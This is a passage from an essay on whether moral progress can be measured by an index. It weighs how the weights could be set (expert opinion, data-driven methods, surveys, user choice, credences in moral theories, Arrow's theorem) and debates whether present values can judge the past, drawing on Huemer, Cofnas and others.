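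Scientists also choose between theories that all have defects, and they have no agreed formula for weighing accuracy against simplicity or scope. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. It was reasonable for astronomers to keep the theory, because it did so well elsewhere and they had nothing better. The defect looked minor until 1915, when Einstein explained it with a new theory. So comparing theories can be rational even when people are unsure how serious each defect is, and even when the best available theory is false.

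Singer thinks the analogy with science fails because a scientific theory has to explain observations of a world outside us. Scientists can't discard an observation without explaining how it went wrong. A moral theory isn't meant to explain why we have our intuitions, and it might reject all of them and still be the best guide to what we ought to do. Singer is right that moral judgements aren't observations of that kind, and a theory can also influence them more easily. An astronomer who likes Newton's theory still sees Mercury where it is, but a philosopher who has defended utilitarianism for years may no longer feel that the sheriff does anything wrong.

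Some philosophers propose to reduce this influence by using the judgements of the public, who mostly have no theory to protect. That would make the evidence more independent, though Hare would say it would also make the evidence more like received opinion.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium often reply to critics that there is no alternative. Scanlon calls it "the only defensible method", and the claim has some support, since the attempts to derive moral progress from the function of morality, the right procedure or self-interest each needed a moral premise. But the lack of an alternative doesn't make the method reliable, and anyone can use it as an excuse. The brutal perfectionist can say that his ideal is plausible, that utilitarianism has defects, and that he too has no other way to defend his theory.

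## Where the weights could come from

Even if Jamieson won the argument about theories and showed that every value on his list belongs there, he would still have no weights for those values. Someone who distrusts moral theory may hope to get the weights from mathematics, statistics or public opinion.

The philosopher Rafael Ruiz de Lira has considered combining measures of GDP, income inequality, democracy and peace into a single metric of social progress. He suspects that this would require strong judgements about trade-offs, such as how many points on a peace index make up for one lost point on a democracy index.

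### Two formulas

The weighted sum for the earlier imaginary country, wL + (1 − w)S, is a weighted arithmetic mean. Here the scores for liberty (L) and solidarity (S) run from 0 to 1, and w is again the weight of liberty. The weighted geometric mean is

L^w × S^(1 − w).

Take a new imaginary country, where liberty rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and solidarity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The arithmetic mean changes by

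0.4w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.7w − 0.3,

so it rises only if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The geometric mean rises if w is above about 0.40. It responds to proportional changes, and liberty has doubled while solidarity has fallen by three-eighths. Someone who gives liberty a weight of 0.41 would find decline with the first formula and progress with the second.

In other cases the geometric mean gives the less favourable result. Suppose two values both start at 0.5, and one rises to 0.9 while the other falls to 0.2. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but the geometric mean falls to the square root of 0.9 × 0.2, which is about 0.42.

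Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, treat both formulas as members of one family:

(wL^r + (1 − w)S^r)^(1/r).

Setting r at 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and lowering it towards 0 brings the score closer to the geometric mean. As r falls further, the score approaches the lower of the two values, until a gain in the higher one has almost no effect. For the country with values of 0.9 and 0.2, the verdict changes when r is about 0.6. Its new score is 0.51 when r is 0.7 and 0.49 when r is 0.5. Few people have moral convictions precise enough to choose between those two settings.

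The same weight can also mean different things in different formulas. With equal weights in an arithmetic mean, a point of solidarity is always worth a point of liberty. In a geometric mean, their relative worth depends on the country's scores. If liberty is at 0.9 and solidarity at 0.2, a small gain in solidarity is worth 4.5 times as much as an equal gain in liberty. So nobody can sensibly say what weight liberty deserves without knowing the formula and the scales.

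### The price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has had to choose weights for its Human Development Index (HDI), which it has published since 1990. The HDI gives equal weight to health, education and income. It isn't an index of moral progress, but its history shows how a formula can contain trade-offs that hardly anyone intended.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example. Life expectancy there was 60.8 years in 2023, which gives a health score of 0.628 on a scale running from 20 to 85 years. The education score was 0.396. Income per head was $3,806, which gives 0.550 on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores:

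(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

Before 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean, so a country could fully offset a fall in its health score with an equal rise in its income score. This fitted badly with the view in UNDP's 2005 report, quoted by Decancq and Lugo, that gains in income or education can't compensate for losses in life expectancy. The geometric mean makes compensation harder as the gap between the scores grows.

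An index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income per head needed to keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by one year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated that under the new formula this price was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per head and shortened the average life by a year would increase the country's HDI. The price of a year was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

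Multiplication explains most of the result for Zimbabwe. The country's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that its income score was nearly zero, and when one factor is nearly zero, a large rise in another adds little to the product. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), Ravallion estimated that Zimbabwe's life expectancy would have to exceed 150 years for its HDI to reach that of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had the second-lowest score.

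The limits of the scales matter too. With Y for income per head and E for life expectancy, the current formula implies that a year of life is worth approximately

Y × ln(Y/100) / (E − 20).

For Benin this is about $340, and for a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82 it is about $6,200. The 20 is the bottom of the health scale, which UNDP chose because no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20 years. If UNDP had chosen 40 instead, the figure for Benin would be about $670. The amount of income that the index treats as equal to a year of life therefore depends partly on a historical fact about mortality.

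Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at UNDP's report office, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that the HDI measures people's capability to pursue different life plans, and that its trade-offs show only how much income and health contribute to this capability. An extra dollar buys food and shelter for the poor but adds almost nothing to the capabilities of the rich, so the dollar value of an extra year of life looks enormous in rich countries by comparison. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replies that UNDP could have made it harder for one component to compensate for another without these trade-offs by using a formula from the economist Satya Chakravarty.

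Rodríguez explains well why the price should be higher in rich countries. But it is hard to believe that 52 cents adds more to a Zimbabwean's capabilities than a year of life does, so the formula looks wrong even as the measure of capabilities he says it is.

According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's formula gives more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings of countries. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* says that the competing formulas produce mostly similar rankings. All these economists test formulas against their own judgements about life, money and particular countries. A person who didn't already have views about the value of a longer life couldn't tell which trade-offs were sensible. Philosophers test moral theories in much the same way.

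### Equal weights and expert opinion

Equal weights look neutral because they favour none of the values on the list. Decancq and Lugo found that the most common weights in indices of well-being are equal weights and others that researchers simply chose. But they also quote two economists who call equal weighting "universally considered to be wrong".

The result depends on how the builder divides up the list. In the country where liberty rose to 0.8 and solidarity fell to 0.5, equal weights give progress, because liberty's weight of one half is more than the 3/7 needed for the index to rise. If the builder replaces solidarity with two entries, care for the sick and help for the poor, both of which fell from 0.8 to 0.5, liberty's weight drops to a third and the index shows a decline, though people's lives are the same in both cases.

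Equal weights can also hide trade-offs that few people would accept openly. The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which Sabina Alkire and Maria Emma Santos developed for UNDP, gives equal weight to health, education and living standards. Ravallion points out that, as a result, a child's death counts as much as a household having a dirt floor, a wood-burning stove and no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car.

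A more modest defence of equal weights is that we don't know which weights are right. Two researchers quoted by Decancq and Lugo would have preferred to weight ten kinds of hardship by their importance to legislators and the public, but had no reliable basis for doing so. That is an honest reason not to choose other weights, but someone who doesn't know whether liberty deserves 0.3 or 0.7 has more reason to report the results for both than the result for 0.5.

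Builders can ask experts for the weights instead. In one method, each expert divides a budget of points among the values. Two researchers did this with 27 sociologists, political scientists, policy makers and educationalists for an index of active citizenship, and used the median answers. In another method, experts compare the values in pairs and say how much more important one is than the other. When another team asked development researchers around the world to weight the parts of the HDI, the average answer didn't differ significantly from equal weights.

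Experts can help with facts, such as how far mutual-aid societies reduce loneliness. But using their weights in a moral index assumes that they also know better than other people how much loneliness matters. If some philosophers do know this better, they presumably learned it by thinking well about morality, so the index's builder would be relying on their moral views without examining them.

### Weights from the data

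Statisticians can calculate weights from the scores themselves. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) is part of a continuing effort to improve these methods, and argues that other weights are arbitrary, particularly when they rest on the opinions of researchers or survey respondents. Decancq and Lugo object to the whole approach. Following the philosopher David Hume, they argue that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts alone, and that how much a value matters is not a fact about the distribution of scores. Three of the methods also give strange results when the values are moral ones.

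The most widely used statistical method for setting weights is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the indicators that captures as much of the variation in the data as possible. This makes sense if all the indicators are rough measures of one underlying thing, as several exam papers may be of mathematical ability. But liberty and solidarity are different values, and societies with more of one may have less of the other. If the analyst standardizes one indicator of each and the two are negatively correlated, the method gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign. If liberty gets the positive weight, losing solidarity raises a country's score. Any sensible index builder would reject that result, but only because she already believes that solidarity is good.

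A second method, used in a poverty index by the economists Desai and Shah, weights each deprivation by the share of the population that doesn't suffer from it, so rarer hardships count for more. The idea is that people feel a lack more keenly when most of their neighbours don't share it. This is plausible for refrigerators, but the same method would give enslavement a weight of 0.99 in a society where one person in a hundred was enslaved, and a weight of 0.4 where sixty in a hundred were.

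Another method gives each country the benefit of the doubt by choosing the weights that produce its highest score. For the country in the first example, this puts all the weight on solidarity in the earlier period and all of it on liberty in the later one, for a score of 0.8 in both. The index would therefore show no change, regardless of how anyone ranks liberty and solidarity. Index builders usually prevent such extremes by setting a minimum weight for each value, but they then have to justify the minimum.

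### Asking people what matters

Surveys at least collect opinions about values. Researchers in the Maldives asked a random sample of people to rank the things that determine their standard of living, and averaged the answers to get weights. A Swedish study weighted each item by the share of the population that considered it a necessity. Decancq and Lugo think such weights avoid Hume's problem because they include people's own valuations.

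Taking the weights from a public survey spares the builder a moral judgment only if the index just describes what the public thinks. If the index is meant to measure whether a country has become morally better, the builder has to assume that public opinion should set the weights. A survey can also leave out the people with most at stake, as would an index that British slave traders could have agreed on. The builder would need a moral reason to insist on asking those people.

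Averaging raises another difficulty. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens give liberty a weight of 0.4 and the others give it 0.8. The average is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56,

which is above 3/7, so the arithmetic index shows progress. But everyone in the majority gives liberty less than 3/7 and thinks the country has declined. The median weight, 0.4, would give the majority's verdict. Choosing the mean or the median is a choice about whether the strength of people's views should count as well as their number.

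Economists often prefer to infer weights from what people would give up. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two imaginary people, one with an income of €50,000 and a health score of 70, and the other with €40,000 and a perfect health score of 100. If both would give up €1,000 for each extra point of health, the first person would be just as content with €20,000 and perfect health, so the second person is better off by this measure. The calculation doesn't use anyone else's opinion about the value of health, and the method can respect differences between people if researchers have enough data.

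This is an attractive way to measure how well someone's life is going for that person, but it has a serious gap as a basis for a moral index. According to the brief, preferences indicate well-being only under certain conditions, one of which is that they are self-interested. If researchers exclude what people want for the sake of others, they can find out what solidarity is worth to those who benefit from it, but not how much anyone thinks they owe to a sick neighbour. Weights calculated from each value's effect on people's life satisfaction have the same gap. They also depend on which influences the researcher leaves out. Decancq and Lugo, for example, mention removing the effect of religious belief, which a devout person might regard as the most important influence.

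Ravallion hopes that publishing an index will start a public debate that can produce better weights. But in the HDI's first twenty years, the debate about it did not change the weights of its three components.

### Letting each user choose

The OECD lets users set the overall weights in its Better Life Index, an online comparison of member countries launched in 2011 and revised in 2025. They rate each of eleven dimensions of well-being from 0 to 10, and the website divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get a weight. Someone who gives 10 to knowledge and skills and 5 to each of the others therefore gives knowledge and skills a weight of 10/60, or about 17 per cent.

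If users rated only liberty and solidarity, someone who rated liberty 6 and solidarity 8 would give liberty a weight of 6/14, or 3/7. At that weight, the country in the first example would have neither improved nor declined. If she raised liberty's rating to 7 she would see progress, and if she lowered it to 5 she would see decline. Few people's feelings about liberty are probably exact enough to tell a 6 from a 7.

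The users' freedom is also limited because the OECD still chooses the dimensions, the indicators and the ends of the scales, and gives equal weight to the indicators within each dimension. Work and job quality, for instance, is the average of scores for employment, the gender wage gap and long working hours, so a user who cares about the wage gap but not about working hours can't weight them separately. The OECD also warns that different versions of the index aren't comparable, so nobody can use successive editions to judge progress.

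*What matters the most to people?* analyses the answers of nearly 130,000 users. Users in OECD countries rated health, education and life satisfaction as most important. Men gave more importance to income than women did, and women gave more to community and work-life balance. For most dimensions, including health, safety and civic engagement, users who were more satisfied with that part of their lives tended to rate it as more important.

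This last pattern might have a harmless explanation. For example, people who care about their health may look after it. But it might also be another case of people getting used to what they lack. An index with user-chosen weights would then give too high a score to a society that had long denied its members a say in politics.

The Better Life Index is a good tool for people who want to see what their own values imply. It produces an index for each set of ratings, and the OECD doesn't have to defend any of them. A defender of a single index would have to explain why one user's ratings are better than another's.

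### Verdicts that survive many weights

Builders who know only a range for each weight can also check whether the verdict is the same throughout that range. This is easy with two values and an arithmetic mean. The change in the first example is 0.7w − 0.3, which is linear in w, so they need to test only the highest and lowest weights that anyone reasonable would give.

Some results hold when the weights change. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, found that some countries keep the same order in the HDI whatever the weights, while the order of others is sensitive to them. Decancq and Ooghe (2010), in *Has the world moved forward?*, tried different weights for 1980 to 2008 and found that welfare across countries, weighted by population, had not got worse. The trend in inequality was less clear, and became ambiguous when longevity or income received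 enough weight.

Other results are less encouraging for measuring progress. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) tested whether the improvements that countries made on the HDI between 1980 and 2013 held under alternative weights, and more than two-thirds did not. In an older study that Decancq and Lugo describe, researchers compared the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. By changing the weights, they could rank any of 134 areas first, and any of 59 areas either first or last.

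Publishers of indices often report instead that rankings with different weights are highly correlated. Ravallion warns that a high correlation can be misleading. When the World Bank compared its ease of doing business ranking with a version that used statistical weights, the correlation was 0.98, but one country still seems to have dropped from about 50th place to 80th.

High correlations mostly mean that the indicators rise and fall together, in which case the weights hardly matter. The hard cases for moral progress arise when one value rises while another falls, and a high correlation across all countries does not help with those cases.

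Testing an index over many weights is much more honest than reporting a single number, and it needs weaker moral premises, though it still needs some. In the published version of their paper, Seth and McGillivray (2018) describe their main normative assumption as a consensus on the lowest and highest weights each component may have. A range from 0 to 1 would require no moral premise beyond the list of components, but it would give no verdict on the country in the example. To narrow the range, the index's builder has to call someone who gives liberty a weight of 0.1 unreasonable.

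### Weighting theories by how likely they are

A person who can't decide between moral theories could weight each one by her confidence in it. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop this idea in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), where they recommend treating uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts. Someone who thinks a mushroom is probably safe will still leave it alone if it might kill her. Similarly, they think, someone who is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible has a reason to avoid it if there is a fair chance that it is seriously wrong.

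To apply the idea to an index, multiply the value that each theory assigns to a change by the person's credence in that theory, meaning her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and add the results. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a change is worth +2, and 0.4 in a theory on which it is worth −5. The total is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−5) = −0.8,

so the change counts as a decline, although she thinks the theory that favours it is more likely to be true.

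This assumes that a unit on the first theory's scale is worth the same as a unit on the second's. Many theories give no reason to think so. A supporter of the second theory could divide all her numbers by five without changing any of her moral views, as someone can switch from centimetres to inches without changing anyone's height. The change would then be worth −1 on her theory, and the total would be

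0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.8.

The same credences and the same moral convictions now yield progress.

Some moral theories share a unit. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether the pain of pigs matters can both measure in units of human pain. It is much less clear how many units of happiness would equal the wrong a Kantian sees in framing an innocent man. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that comparisons between theories are sometimes possible, but accept that they may not always be.

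Even when theories share a unit, the one with the highest stakes can outweigh all the others. If she has a credence of just 0.01 in a theory on which a loss of religious faith is worth −1,000, that theory contributes −10 to the total, which outweighs everything else in the example.

#### Putting theories on a common scale

When theories have no common unit, philosophers have proposed several ways to give them equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposes stretching or shrinking each theory's scale until the distance between its best and worst options is the same for every theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. For theories that only rank options, they use a voting method called the Borda count. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every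 option ranked above it. They then multiply these points by the credence in the theory and add up the results for each option.

Suppose a country has changed from state A to state B, and there is also a third possible state, C. The theories value them as follows:

| State | First theory (credence 0.6) | Second theory (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 4 |

The next table gives the value of the change from A to B under each method, first when only A and B are considered and then when C is included.

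| Method | A and B only | With C included |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | +0.20 | −0.28 |
| Equal variance | +0.40 | −0.65 |
| Borda | +0.40 | −0.40 |

With each of the three methods, adding a state C that the country was never in changes the result from progress to decline. On the first theory, C is so good that the step from A to B is small by comparison, while on the second theory that step is still the largest. The builder could prevent this by fixing the list of states in advance, perhaps by including every possible society. But then she would have to decide how to count possible societies, and a list with many variations on one kind of society could give different results from a list with few.

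Giving the theories equal influence is also a substantive choice. If a theory holds that hardly anything matters apart from avoiding gratuitous cruelty, its small differences in value would have to be scaled up until they counted as much as a utilitarian's large ones, and even its supporters might object to that.

### Arrow's theorem

These difficulties aren't due to a lack of ingenuity. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining several people's rankings into one, and it applies equally well to the rankings of several theories. If there are at least three states and a finite number of theories, no method that uses only the theories' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

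1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It produces a complete and consistent ranking, without gaps or cycles.
3. If every theory ranks one state above another, so does the combined ranking.
4. The combined ranking of two states depends only on how the theories rank those two.
5. No single theory always prevails when it prefers one state to another, whatever the other theories imply.

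Each familiar method fails at least one condition. The unanimity rule leaves gaps in the ranking, and majority voting can produce cycles. Borda's method breaks the fourth condition, as the example with C shows. Following whichever theory one has most confidence in avoids gaps and cycles, but it breaks the fifth condition by letting that theory alone determine the ranking.

Decancq and Lugo cite Arrow's theorem when they argue that any single set of weights will judge some people by values they don't share. Their claim follows just from the fact that people disagree. Arrow also proved that a fair procedure for combining their rankings can't always be found, even if everyone is willing to compromise.

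One way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than the theories' rankings. If the theories have a common unit, multiplying each theory's values by its credence and adding the results satisfies all the other conditions. The theorem therefore rules out only a single index built from rankings alone. Equalising the theories' ranges or variances doesn't supply the missing information about how much is at stake on each theory.

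The second way out is to limit disagreement. Suppose everyone accepts that only liberty and solidarity count, uses the same scales and the arithmetic mean, and differs only about liberty's weight. If the number of voters is odd and their weights all differ, majority voting never produces a cycle, because the majority always agrees with the voter whose weight is in the middle. Public opinion then works as a source of weights, at least as a procedure. With a third value, majority voting can produce a cycle again, for example when one voter cares mostly about liberty, another about solidarity and another about equality.

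### Where the credences come from

The builder who relies on credences also has to explain what the total means. The change was worth +2 on the first theory and −5 on the second, so the weighted total of −0.8 isn't its value on either theory. A cautious person may have good reason to use that total when deciding whether to support a similar change tomorrow. But it is a much odder answer to whether the country became morally better, since she believes that it probably did.

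Her credence of 0.6 in the first theory also needs explaining. She reached it by considering how credible the theory's principles are and how bad its verdicts seem, whereas a doctor might observe how often a treatment works. Her credences are therefore judgements of plausibility, with all the problems such judgements have. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord could fairly reply that everyone who thinks about ethics has to make such judgements, and that it is better to admit some doubt than to act as if one theory were certain.

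But two careful people can still use the same method and the same scales and reach opposite verdicts. With p for the credence in the first theory, the total is

2p − 5(1 − p) = 7p − 5,

which is positive only if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A reader with a credence of 0.8 gets +0.6 and finds progress where the first reader found decline. To settle their disagreement, they would have to go back to the arguments for and against the two theories.

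## Whether present values may judge the past and bind the future

Someone who builds an index to compare 1600 with 2000 usually judges people of the past by the values of her own time, and they can't argue back as living people can. A person living in 1600 would have used different values and might have reached the opposite verdict. Unless she can say why her values are better, her index may show only that people have come to agree with her.

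### The random walk

*Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses this problem through two characters, Obert and Subhan. Obert believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that if we measure progress by how close people came to our present values, we will see steady progress even if values have followed a random walk, in which each step is random.

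A model from Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025) makes it easy to check Subhan's claim. A society has 26 values, labelled A to Z, each with a strength between −1 and +1. Suppose that in every generation each value moves up or down by 0.1 on the toss of a coin. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the typical distance between today's values and those of k generations ago is

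√(26 × 0.1² × k) ≈ 0.51√k.

The typical distance from present values is about 2.0 for sixteen generations ago, 1.0 for four generations ago and 0 for today. A historian who scored each generation by its closeness to us would generally see improvement, which would seem to speed up toward the present. By the same measure, she should expect decline in the future, because the typical distance will be 2.0 again sixteen generations from now. Every generation that used its own values as the standard would rank itself highest.

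Not everyone thinks our present values are the best there can be. Yudkowsky is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine a future civilisation that regards them as people and condemns us for how we treated them. But he recognises that this doesn't prove past changes were improvements. Defining progress as the spread of one of our values, such as democracy, doesn't help him either, because he would still want to know how people who had never valued democracy came to value it. He is looking for a direction in the way people acquire their ideals.

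One reader of the post suggested a case where the change is clearly an improvement. Suppose people have always believed that anyone with a rich mental and social life deserves equal treatment, and they discover that a group they had excluded has such a life. If they then treat the group as equals, they have improved by a principle they already held. This may describe part of the decline of racism, but it doesn't cover cases where the principle itself changed, as when people stopped admiring conquerors.

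Subhan's argument defeats an index that only measures agreement with present values, but it is weaker against an index whose values have some other support. Someone who counts abolition as progress can point to what slavery did to enslaved people, and that reason would be just as good if public opinion turned in favour of slavery.

### Each age by its own weights

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. They compare the cost of a basket of goods at two dates, but people buy different things at the later date. They can price either the old basket or the new one at both dates, and the two methods may give different rates of inflation.

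Suppose that over several centuries a country's piety falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and its liberty rises from 0.3 to 0.8. People in the earlier age give piety a weight of 0.7 and liberty 0.3. People in the later age give piety 0.2 and liberty 0.8.

| Weights used | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier age's | 0.72 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| Later age's | 0.42 | 0.72 | +0.30 |

With these figures, people in each age give their own society 0.72 and think the other much worse. If we scored each age by its own weights, the index would show no change between two very different societies.

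Both values move by 0.5, in opposite directions, so the change in the index is v − 0.5, where v is the weight of liberty. Averaging the two ages' weights gives v = 0.55 and an improvement of 0.05. Economists do something similar when they take the geometric mean of the two inflation rates, expressed as price ratios. This makes sense if shoppers' tastes stay the same, because under standard assumptions the true change in the cost of living then lies between the two rates. In the moral index, the weights correspond to tastes, and they have changed, so there may be no true figure in between. Averaging also gives both ages equal authority, which someone who thinks the earlier age was wrong to burn heretics has no obvious reason to accept.

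It may also seem unfair to mark people down for lacking an idea that nobody around them had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* summarises Thomas Nagel's view that people could always have recognised the reasons against slavery by reflection, but that the reasons for freedom of religion were out of reach for people under feudalism, who had no modern understanding of the state. An index that measures states of affairs can give a thirteenth-century kingdom a low score for burning heretics without blaming anyone, since the heretics suffered whatever their judges were able to understand. If the index instead measures how often people act rightly, as the other half of the Naïve Conception suggests, Nagel's distinction may affect the score.

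### Ethnocentrism

The charge of ethnocentrism is much the same objection applied to other cultures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jamieson concedes that his confidence in his list may come from the liberal culture of his own time. His index ranks a society that honours warriors or paternal authority as backward, but members of that society might consider his society backward by their own values.

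Such disagreements also occur in the present. *Moral Progress, Judgments, and Genealogy* (Zhou, 2023) describes how the Taliban expelled Afghanistan's women's ministry from its building in Kabul and replaced it with a ministry for promoting virtue and preventing vice. By giving the new ministry that name, the Taliban present its work as moral improvement, while liberals regard the change as a terrible step backwards. Zhou thinks liberals beg the question if they defend their verdict by appealing to liberal values, because the Taliban reject those values.

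Zhou illustrates the danger with an invented story about Japanese monks who build a theory of the world out of folklore. When Dutch visitors see a volcano erupt but see no angry spirit, the monks conclude that the Dutch can't perceive what is happening. The theory is coherent because the monks have ignored everyone who disagrees with it. A theory of progress built entirely from liberal verdicts could have the same fault.

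Zhou's remedy is to compare, case by case, how people on each side came to hold their beliefs. In 1836, for example, the US House of Representatives began to set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. A belief that people protect by refusing to hear objections deserves less trust, and one needn't be a liberal to accept this. The test favours the abolitionists here, but it won't always favour liberals, who also prefer not to hear the other side on some subjects.

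According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that a change from one set of values to another is only ever a conversion, which looks like progress to the converts because they now hold the new values. Prinz still allows that abolishing slavery could be an improvement in some non-moral way, such as greater well-being, stability or consistency. But anyone who made an index of these would have to decide whose well-being counts, since slavery was very good for some slaveholders.

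### Progress and empire

Postcolonial critics object to what people have done with rankings of societies, as well as to the standards behind them. Hegel arranged world history in four stages, beginning with the "Oriental despotism" of China, India and Persia and ending in the Prussia of his own day. Kant thought Europe would probably give laws to the rest of the world eventually.

Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, uses the philosopher Thomas McCarthy's term "convergence model" for the view that progress makes ways of life more alike. In Kant's version, other peoples improve by becoming more European. Sodoma claims that such a history made it easier to present some aspects of colonial rule as a necessary evil, or even as a duty. She doesn't claim that Kant wrote his history to justify colonies, or that it would succeed in justifying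 them.

A defender of an index can reply that a higher score gives nobody the right to rule anyone else. Colonial rule is also wrong by the standards on Jamieson's list, which include liberty and power for marginalised groups. In his notes, Jamieson cites works on the destruction of the native peoples of the Americas and objects to a remark by the philosopher Richard Rorty that seems to him to suggest that Europeans and Americans lead the world in morality as they do in wealth. Critics who call colonialism unjust are themselves relying on a moral standard, and Jamieson shares it.

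This reply is fair, but it misses the problem of whom an index covers. The sociologist Aníbal Quijano argues that Europe was built with the unpaid labour, skills and resources of the people it colonised. Suppose a country of 10 million people raises its liberty score from 0.4 to 0.6 while it enslaves the 5 million people of a colony, whose score falls from 0.5 to 0. An index of the home country alone shows a large improvement, while an index of everyone under its rule falls from 0.43 to 0.40. Someone who compares European countries only with their own pasts could therefore record the benefits of empire and leave out most of the harms.

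Sodoma's alternative is a functional standard like Kitcher's. Different moralities can serve the same function equally well, so societies can improve without becoming more alike. An index of this kind might never rank one society against another. That matters little to someone who only wants to know whether her own country has improved, but she may face the same problem, because the pious country and the free one may have as little in common as two foreign cultures, even though one grew out of the other.

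### Huemer's argument from convergence

Evidence that people have been moving towards moral truth would give present values a better claim to judge the past. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that such evidence exists. Huemer is a moral realist, and he uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

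Huemer points out that slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but by about 2011 half were. Governments have abolished torture in most of the world and given women the vote. Huemer thinks the British Empire collapsed because the British had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors, and he suggests that Genghis Khan would have had Gandhi killed at once for protesting.

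Huemer gives three reasons to think these moral changes were not a random walk. They concerned many separate issues but all fit one coherent outlook, they continued in the same direction for centuries, and they reached almost every society. Genetic change is far too slow to explain them. Americans, for example, did not abandon legal segregation in the 1960s because racists were having fewer children. If each reform had its own local cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all went in the same direction.

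Huemer thinks the best explanation for the spread of liberal values is that liberalism is true and people have gradually discovered this. He compares this to science, where the ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about the origin of the land, but astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed. Since he believes that moral facts can't cause anything, he attributes the change to people who see moral truths more clearly than their neighbours. They persuade others to accept modest reforms, after which further reforms become easier.

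Subhan's objection doesn't refute this argument. Someone who hates liberalism could agree that the changes were coherent, widespread and in one direction, so Huemer isn't just defining progress as similarity to the present. It is harder to infer from this trend that liberal values are true.

### Explaining the trend without moral truth

Nathan Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, thinks that self-interest and empathy can explain the trend. On his account, our distant ancestors lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the weaker men joined forces against them. All the nomadic foragers anthropologists have observed share the meat of large animals and prevent any man from ruling the others. Hierarchy returned when farming made large populations and armies possible. Since then, oppressed majorities have demanded better treatment whenever they had the chance,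 because people dislike being bullied and killed. As life became safer, people also grew more sensitive to violence and more able to sympathise with others.

If this is right, the recent trend is partly a return to something very old. But foragers were not liberal towards outsiders. In the groups covered by one survey, warfare caused between 8 and 59 per cent of male deaths.

Cofnas's account explains some facts that Huemer's leaves puzzling. White American colonists declared that all men are created equal and went on owning slaves. If they had perceived a truth about equality, it is odd that they applied it mainly to themselves, but self-interest would explain it. Equality has also spread much further within countries than between them. In a 2017 survey, 57 per cent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 per cent thought it spent too little,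 although aid was less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. Self-interest is less able to explain growing concern for animals, which can't vote or riot for better treatment, so Cofnas has to appeal to empathy there.

Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth. Powerful people promote beliefs that suit them, weaker people promote others, and the outcome depends on who has more influence. Empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A realist could answer that empathy lets us perceive that suffering is bad, whatever its origin, and Cofnas replies that the realist must show this. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's explanation has a gap. One weak point is the assumption that self-interest has nothing to do with moral truth. Lumer, for example, derives his moral standard from what is good for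 each individual, so he might regard people's demands for better treatment as excellent evidence of what morality requires.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also argues that the history fits antirealism better. He appeals to socialisation, shared technology, economic ties and lessons drawn from events such as the world wars. According to Cofnas, Hopster thinks it is partly an accident that the values now spreading through global culture are liberal. Cofnas disagrees, because he thinks people in every society have reasons of their own to want liberal treatment. If Hopster is right, another powerful culture could have spread quite different values, and might still do so.

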